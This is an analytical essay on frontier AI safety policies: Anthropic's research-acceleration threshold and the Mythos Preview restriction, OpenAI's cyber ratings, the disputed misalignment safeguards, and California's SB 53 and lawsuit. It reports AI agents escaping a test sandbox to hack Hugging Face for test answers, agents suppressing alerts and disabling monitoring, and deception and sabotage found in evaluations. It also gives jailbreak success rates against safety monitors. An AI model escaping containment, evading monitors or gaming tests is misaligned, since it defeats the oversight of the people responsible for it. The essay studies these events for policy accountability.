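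Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers models capable of greatly accelerating research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. Reviewers see a fuller version of the report than the public does and can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic does not have to change anything after a bad review.

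A low rating can reflect a model's limited abilities rather than strong safeguards. For new types of weapon, the only current safeguard that Anthropic lists in its summary is continued monitoring of what its models can do. It rated the risk low because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet give well-resourced teams useful help. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" because it thought the model was far from able to do all of that work. For sabotage, it relied partly on safeguards: internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals. Anthropic removed an appendix from the public version, so outsiders cannot see everything behind the ratings.

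For new weapons and automated research, then, the residual risk was low mostly because the inherent risk was low. Neither a level nor the ratings alone could have shown this. But models are quickly becoming more capable, so the inherent risk in these two areas is likely to rise. If it does, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to report the higher risk, but in most circumstances it does not require the company to hold back a model until its safeguards are sufficient.

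## Anthropic in 2026: a research threshold met and a model held back without one

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share filing that it had met one of the four thresholds in its policy, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Meeting this threshold obliged the company to do very little. Seven months earlier, it had kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, although none of the four thresholds concerns hacking.

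### Two ways to meet the research threshold

Anthropic worries that automated AI research could make every other danger in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) arrive much sooner. The policy, in force since 8 July, sets out two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research.

One way to meet the research threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

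The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also at twice the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

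Because AI progress compounds from year to year, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which multiplies "effective" computing power by 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress and multiply effective computing power by 81 (9 × 9).

The demands on researchers are larger still, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose that computing power still only triples. To reach 81, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers have to make three years' progress in one. They also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally,

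pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments grows only as before, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. But a company whose researchers had only become twice as productive would be far below the threshold, and Anthropic also distinguishes in its policy between doubling productivity and reaching the threshold.

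Anthropic changed the definition in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change excluded cases where AI helps a great deal but other things slow down, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic's reason was that a steady trend doesn't suggest a runaway one. The change made the threshold harder to meet and took effect a week before the cut-off date for the next Risk Report. However, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so the new definition had not let it avoid that finding.

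### What follows from meeting it

Next to the threshold, Anthropic lists what it will do as a company. According to a footnote, the list summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and related documents, and adds no separate plans. The duties that depend on the threshold are in other parts of the policy.

| Measure | Does it depend on the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Research projects on unusually strong security | No |
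| Logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and misconduct by staff or models | No |
| Regular tests of Claude's behaviour, including studies of its internal workings | No |
| In-house testers who find jailbreaks better than the outsiders Anthropic rewards for them | No |
| Risk Reports on progress with all of these | No, Anthropic publishes them every three to six months anyway |
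| Outside review of any Risk Report that leaves out important information | Yes |
| Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case for safety | Yes |
| Match competitors' safeguards, with a delay if necessary, when all those with similar models are well protected | Yes |

The logs and the security projects could matter a great deal, though Anthropic had already planned them. If AI does most of a company's research, staff may no longer understand everything that happens there, and complete logs would help them catch a model sabotaging its successor.

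The two duties to delay will rarely apply, because both depend on what competitors have. Companies keep their best models secret for months, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little to tell what competitors have.

The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But a company can meet the threshold through the overall pace of its research without any single model having crossed it, and it is then unclear whether the policy requires a review.

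Anthropic asks much more of the industry. At this threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover the developer's own employees, up to the chief executive. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for sabotage and for known types of weapon, but for this threshold it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees".

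### From the August report to the November filing

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic reported that AI had markedly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with a private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one early indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

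The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any such measurement. It mattered only because the threshold was 2, so Anthropic could tell the public it was on the safer side.

Anthropic also reported in August that it had a stronger internal model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. The company was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

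At Anthropic's invitation, METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies do give it access to their models.

On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of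 the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders cannot easily check this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration rests on the unreleased models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to say where the removals mattered and did so.

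On the same day, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thought from the public version alone that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

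Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its main risks to investors. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company added a warning to its prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. In the same amendment, it admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

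Eight days later, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found new wording in the amendment. Anthropic had decided that it met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that describes a new model and its tests), it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

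The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Counting expected progress is sensible, since benchmarks show a faster trend only after researchers have built the models that produce it, and a company that waited for benchmarks would always act late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and that Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

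### What changed afterwards

Little seems to have changed in practice. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August report. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, so it is unclear whether any model now counts as "highly capable".

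In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

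One might have expected a safeguard like that waiting period to accompany the research threshold, since it would slow the process the threshold is meant to detect. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. Outside evaluators have started work inside the company. This is a real change, but Anthropic had committed to it in Amodei's September essay, two months before it declared the threshold met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the first version of the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in the evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

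None of this is policy–practice decoupling. The rule required so little that Anthropic did not break it, and the label did not displace any safeguards, since the planned work continued. The weakness is in the design, because the threshold marks what may be the most serious development in the policy but brings only one firm new duty, a review. METR had already carried out that review, at least for the part of the August report on automated research.

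The threshold still had some use as a warning. It gave METR and Anthropic a specific question to debate, and it led the company to tell the public something important about its own research. But investors could read the same news as a selling point. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without such AI. A chemical company has no reason to boast of being in the top risk tier, but an AI company that announces a dramatic acceleration of its research may well see its shares rise. It therefore has less reason to avoid this label than the others in its policy, and less reason to slow down once the label applies.

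### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to secure their own software. A model that can break into software can also help the software's owners find its weak points, and the restriction gave defenders a head start.

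No threshold required Anthropic to hold the model back. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect on 2 April, and Anthropic's log of changes records no cyber threshold added or removed between February and July.

None of Anthropic's existing thresholds caused it to hold the model back. Before the announcement, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people with virology and with planning a biological catastrophe, and it already had its ASL-3 safeguards for that danger. It judged that the model did not meet the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of its assessment. The clarification about pausing that Anthropic added in April allowed the company to hold a model back but did not require it to.

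People disagreed about whether the danger justified the restriction. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, or turn known weaknesses into working attacks. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model helped much in practice with finding flaws.

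That is reasonable support for Anthropic's decision. Many organisations take weeks or months to patch a published flaw, and a tool that quickly turns published flaws into attacks is dangerous during that time even if it discovers nothing new. But if the trend held, the restriction could achieve only a limited amount, because other developers would have comparable models within about seven months, whatever Anthropic did with its own.

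On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so a user who asked for something risky could still get an answer, but not from the model with the dangerous skills.

Anthropic did nearly what an if-then commitment would have required. It found a dangerous capability, kept the model from the public, and released a similar one once it had safeguards for it. It did this without a tier, a threshold or a published promise. The order of events is better evidence than any label that the safeguards affected what the company did, but it doesn't show how well they worked. Judging that would require knowing how often skilled attackers avoided being routed to the weaker model, and how many flaws the organisations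 in Project Glasswing repaired before others could exploit them.

How much the restriction cost Anthropic is also uncertain. The company gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months, but it could afford to. Rijo reports revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million for the quarter that covered most of that time. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to offer the model widely, since in the following quarter it spent $5 billion on computing at short notice and at higher prices. And news of a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Anthropic may still have been sincerely concerned about hacking, but each of these possibilities makes the decision less of a sacrifice, and so weaker evidence of what the company would do if holding back a model meant losing a lot of money.

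Keeping a model from customers also doesn't limit its use inside the company. Anthropic could decline to release Model 2 and still use it to help with research. Limits on release address most of the danger of hacking by outsiders, but the danger from automated research begins with the developer's own use of the model, so an unreleased model can contribute to it as much as a released one.

### Whether unforced restraint is enough

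In April, then, the public got a strong safeguard that no tier required, while the tier reached in November brought hardly any safeguard. A defender of Anthropic's newer approach could argue that judgement worked better than rules, because the people who wrote the policy had not foreseen that hacking would become urgent before automated research did, and managers who had to wait for a formal threshold might have released Mythos Preview in the meantime.

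The objection is that nobody can count on Anthropic to hold back a model again. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, argues that the 2023 promise to pause was the only one that ever bound the company. Once that promise was gone, Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and only then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. Amodei disagrees, writing that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The Mythos episode fits both accounts, since Anthropic held the model back and could afford to do so.

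Even if Anthropic had written a cyber threshold, it could have dropped it, as it dropped its promise to pause when keeping that promise looked too burdensome. But it had to rewrite a public document to drop the promise, and journalists and critics noticed. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, outsiders could have called the decision reckless, but nobody could have shown that it broke the company's policy, and employees who objected would have had no rule to cite. The same will be true of the next model with unusual hacking skills, unless Anthropic adds a threshold for those skills or a law like the one Amodei proposes takes part of the decision away from the company.

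## OpenAI's High cyber rating and the disputed safeguard

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A California law requiring large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks had taken effect the month before. Within days of the release, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of leaving out a safeguard that its framework lists for a High rating.

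### From four levels to two thresholds

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. It ran its capability tests on a model without safeguards and again with them, and the second score determined what the company could do. It could release a model that scored medium or below, and continue developing one that scored high or below.

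OpenAI later called this approach "flawed". A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test made up of them, but it may still be able to answer them, and somebody with a working jailbreak can use that ability. The second score could therefore make a model look safe because nobody had tried hard enough to get round its safeguards.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower levels because they had played no practical role. A model is now High if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if they open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers assign the tier using a version of the model that almost never refuses requests.

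The old score was meant to reflect residual risk in the product people would use, whereas "High" now reflects inherent risk. OpenAI may release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

OpenAI judges a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. Its Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards and the remaining risk. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Assessing safeguards separately is sounder than running the same test twice, but it means outsiders can't judge how safe the product is from the tier alone.

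### What a High rating requires

The safeguards differ between the three dangers that OpenAI tracks.

| Danger | A model is High if it can | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Give novices meaningful help to make known weapons | Security controls; protection against misuse before outside release |
| Cyberattacks | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; protection against misuse for outside release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use; contributions to better cyberdefence |
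| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |

For all three dangers, a Critical rating means that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

Only the cyber row includes protection against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions. A model that hacks well could defeat the monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) that OpenAI uses to control the model's other risks. This could happen inside the company before customers have access to the model.

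In an appendix, OpenAI lists five claims that could show it is protected against a misaligned model:

- The model cannot carry out such harm on its own.
- Its values hold up in unfamiliar situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out harm.
- People and other AI systems watch it closely enough to stop it.
- It lacks the access it would need, for instance to the internet.

OpenAI may rely on one or more of these claims, as long as they address every plausible route to severe harm it knows of.

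### The safeguards OpenAI applied

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests. In one set, it completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI considered these results necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, the model failed every scenario in a set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI still treated the model as High because the company could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold for that rating. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4.

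The protection against misuse was in place at launch. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and an automated monitor checked conversations about cybersecurity. The company sent some risky requests to a weaker model and could restrict or ban accounts. People who often used the model for sensitive security work had to verify their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale. The High rating therefore affected the product and probably cost OpenAI some sales.

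These protections had weaknesses. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 78% of the prompts and 89% of the answers it should have flagged, and most of what it flagged was lower-risk. Testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours of searching. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, and that jailbreak worked on about 78% of the requests in a test set when the institute could try each request up to 200 times.

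Both groups were mainly testing the monitor. A real attacker who made 200 attempts would also give OpenAI many chances to notice and close the account. OpenAI relied on this when it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It listed specific weaknesses, such as banned users returning under new identities, but unlike Anthropic, which gave a figure of 10 to 20% of days, it published no estimate of how often its protection would fail.

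### The safeguard that critics said was missing

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was concerned with OpenAI's own use of the model. It argued that a High cyber rating required protection against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put that protection in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. It said it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy on "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts had confirmed this.

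OpenAI had already explained its position in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read to mean that every model with a High cyber rating needed the safeguards for internal use. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous and thought OpenAI was avoiding admitting that it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI instead published its interpretation in the same document that announced the first model to which the rule might apply. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. In both cases, outsiders learned how the company understood its promise only around the release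 of a model the promise might cover.

### Two readings of the same table

For High cyber capability, the framework's table requires safeguards "against misalignment" that meet the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". The scale of internal use is the only condition in the table entry, which refers to the appendix for details.

OpenAI relies on wording in the risk column, where it warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get around its sandboxes or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

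OpenAI's interpretation has some support. The last column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard responds to a risk in the same row. The only risk in that row that involves a model escaping OpenAI's control depends on autonomy. If a model lacks autonomy, that risk is absent and the safeguard has no purpose.

The appendix is hard to reconcile with this. The first claim it lists is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI is to support with tests of long-range autonomy. A developer can therefore meet the requirement by showing that its model lacks autonomy. If the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no developer could use this claim.

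Another table in the framework is less helpful. Its entry on long-range autonomy promises a "misalignment" safeguards report for models that are High or Critical in any tracked danger. Critics could take this to cover all such models. OpenAI could answer that the entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy, and a neighbouring entry supports that answer by referring to "the discovered capability".

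On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better, and outsiders had only the text to go by. OpenAI's later account of what it meant may still be true, since the sentence about autonomy shows which danger its staff had in mind.

The two readings are also closer in practice than they appear, because under both of them OpenAI needed good evidence that the model lacked autonomy. Showing this could have met the requirement under the Midas Project's reading, and the lack of autonomy was the reason the requirement did not apply under OpenAI's.

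OpenAI had little evidence, and acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no firm threshold. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. Other evidence in the system card is mixed. Irregular found that the model often gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard security problems over tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the network exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

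OpenAI's definitions make this harder to defend. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It has long-range autonomy if it can carry out enough steps to cause a High-level harm, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. These abilities are nearly the same, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate such attacks. It is hard to see, then, how OpenAI could have been confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

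OpenAI applied safeguards against hacking even though it was uncertain whether the model had the ability. It was also uncertain about autonomy, but there it required evidence of the ability before it would apply safeguards. The hacking safeguards mostly restricted customers, whereas safeguards against misalignment would have restricted OpenAI's own researchers. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that difference influenced the decision.

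OpenAI did have some protection, since it had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months. It took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its developers. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested the model, found low but nonzero rates of deception. It also found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and warned that such gains weaken any safety argument based on what a model cannot do.

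The monitoring checked the model's actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. The model was probably not very dangerous inside the company in February, and the safeguard may have made little difference at that point. But OpenAI was using a High model internally without a protection that its framework, on the most natural reading, required, and it had no reliable test to show that the protection was unnecessary. For this one safeguard, that is policy–practice decoupling or something very near it, although the same tier did lead OpenAI to adopt several other safeguards on time.

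### California's SB 53

Disputes like this can now bring legal penalties as well as damage a company's reputation. California's SB 53 requires major AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines those risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

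SB 53 thus gives companies a stronger reason to keep their promises than the embarrassment Karnofsky had counted on, but the companies still decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little of a developer, which must adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. He thought requirements this light made a violation "especially embarrassing".

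OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide on them, so the people who have to obey the rules can also rewrite them. SB 53 may encourage vaguer rules, because precise promises are easier to enforce and a company that could be fined for breaking one has a reason to leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's ambiguous sentence dates from April 2025, before the law existed, so the company did not write it to avoid a fine, but the ambiguity still gave it a defence once the law applied.

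In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Wiener softened the second bill to overcome industry opposition, and he still considers the law strong.

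### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dispute over internal safeguards became much more serious in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model.

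The intrusion involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. The agents gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face discovered and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

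KQED reported that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. This was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which has testers measure what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses. The models were therefore least protected while OpenAI was measuring how dangerous they were. Filters for customers could not have helped, so OpenAI had to rely on containment and monitoring, two of the protections against misalignment that critics had asked about in February.

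Several experts argued that the High rating was too low. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Calvin and Johnston, who both thought the models appeared to meet the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

A model can be rated Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. The first is the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A single break-in cannot show that, and Johnston acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. The second is the ability to devise and carry out "novel" strategies for attacking "hardened" targets, "given only a high level desired goal". This fits the incident better, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack within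 the test and they chose an outside target themselves. But whether they met the threshold depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the strategy was, and the framework does not define "hardened" or "novel".

OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid a Critical rating. It had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, so the rating would have required it to stop development until it did. Karnofsky described the same kind of pressure at Anthropic. OpenAI did later rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

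Critics also returned to the missing safeguard. In February OpenAI had argued that it needed protection against misalignment only for models with long-range autonomy. These models had now worked for days without human direction, so that argument no longer applied to them. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI might have argued instead that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", since the framework does not make clear whether the term covers tests.

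OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a review with outside advisers and a public technical report. In that report, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had got past its controls and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring.

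The High tier was meant to bring about safeguards like these, and OpenAI strengthened them after an attack on another company. Earlier compliance might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already had a sandbox and the models escaped from it. But a monitor that could intervene while the models were acting would have given OpenAI a chance to stop them before Hugging Face had to.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only those that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. According to KQED, the law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI still had a separate duty to follow its published framework.

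### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit is based on two older and more general laws, not on SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites both on its title page. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with rights the public shares.

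The opening paragraphs accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. They also allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but don't mention the Preparedness Framework or SB 53. Either could still become relevant, because a breach of SB 53 might count as an "unlawful" practice under the competition law, and a published framework is evidence of what a company told the public it would do.

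Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The company admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI had given this danger in the cyber row of its framework as the reason for requiring protection against misalignment.

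OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards. His first point has some support. Four days before the state sued, a group of advocacy organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, over AI agents acting outside human control. But OpenAI learned of this attack from its victim, and problems at other companies do not explain that.

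The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. It could instead count misleading statements, for example, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. These demands probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

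Under the older laws, the state can avoid the argument about the framework's wording. To prove a public nuisance, it has to show that OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, whatever tier the company had assigned its models. It does not have to show that the models were Critical or that a safeguard depended on long-range autonomy. That case may be easier to win, but a court could decide it without ruling on how strictly SB 53 holds a company to an ambiguous promise.

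## OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was still developing. It confirmed the rating, the highest in its system, on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated Critical. Between the announcement and the release, OpenAI paused some of its work and strengthened its protections. Risk tiers are meant to prompt such measures, but the break-in had given OpenAI reasons to do much of this even without the rating.

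### What Critical means

OpenAI's August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), applied the framework's two alternative conditions for a Critical rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-secured critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-secured targets when given only a general goal. The framework promised to halt development at this tier but did not list safeguards for it, so OpenAI had to write the standard for Critical models while it had one waiting for release.

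OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the best evidence for the rating, which came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and a goal, but no ideas of their own. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran code on the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's security features, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a separate test, Astra started with limited access to a hardened operating system and took full control of it within 12 hours.

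Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks that use known flaws, is weaker evidence. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a large improvement. The model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

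OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra had not beaten "many" hardened systems. It assigned the top tier anyway, which counts in its favour. But by then it considered its safeguards ready, so it could assign that rating without risking a halt to the project.

### The pauses

OpenAI described two overlapping pauses. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped certain large-scale training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to improve the security of its training systems. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), its statement confirming the rating. On 7 August it also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.

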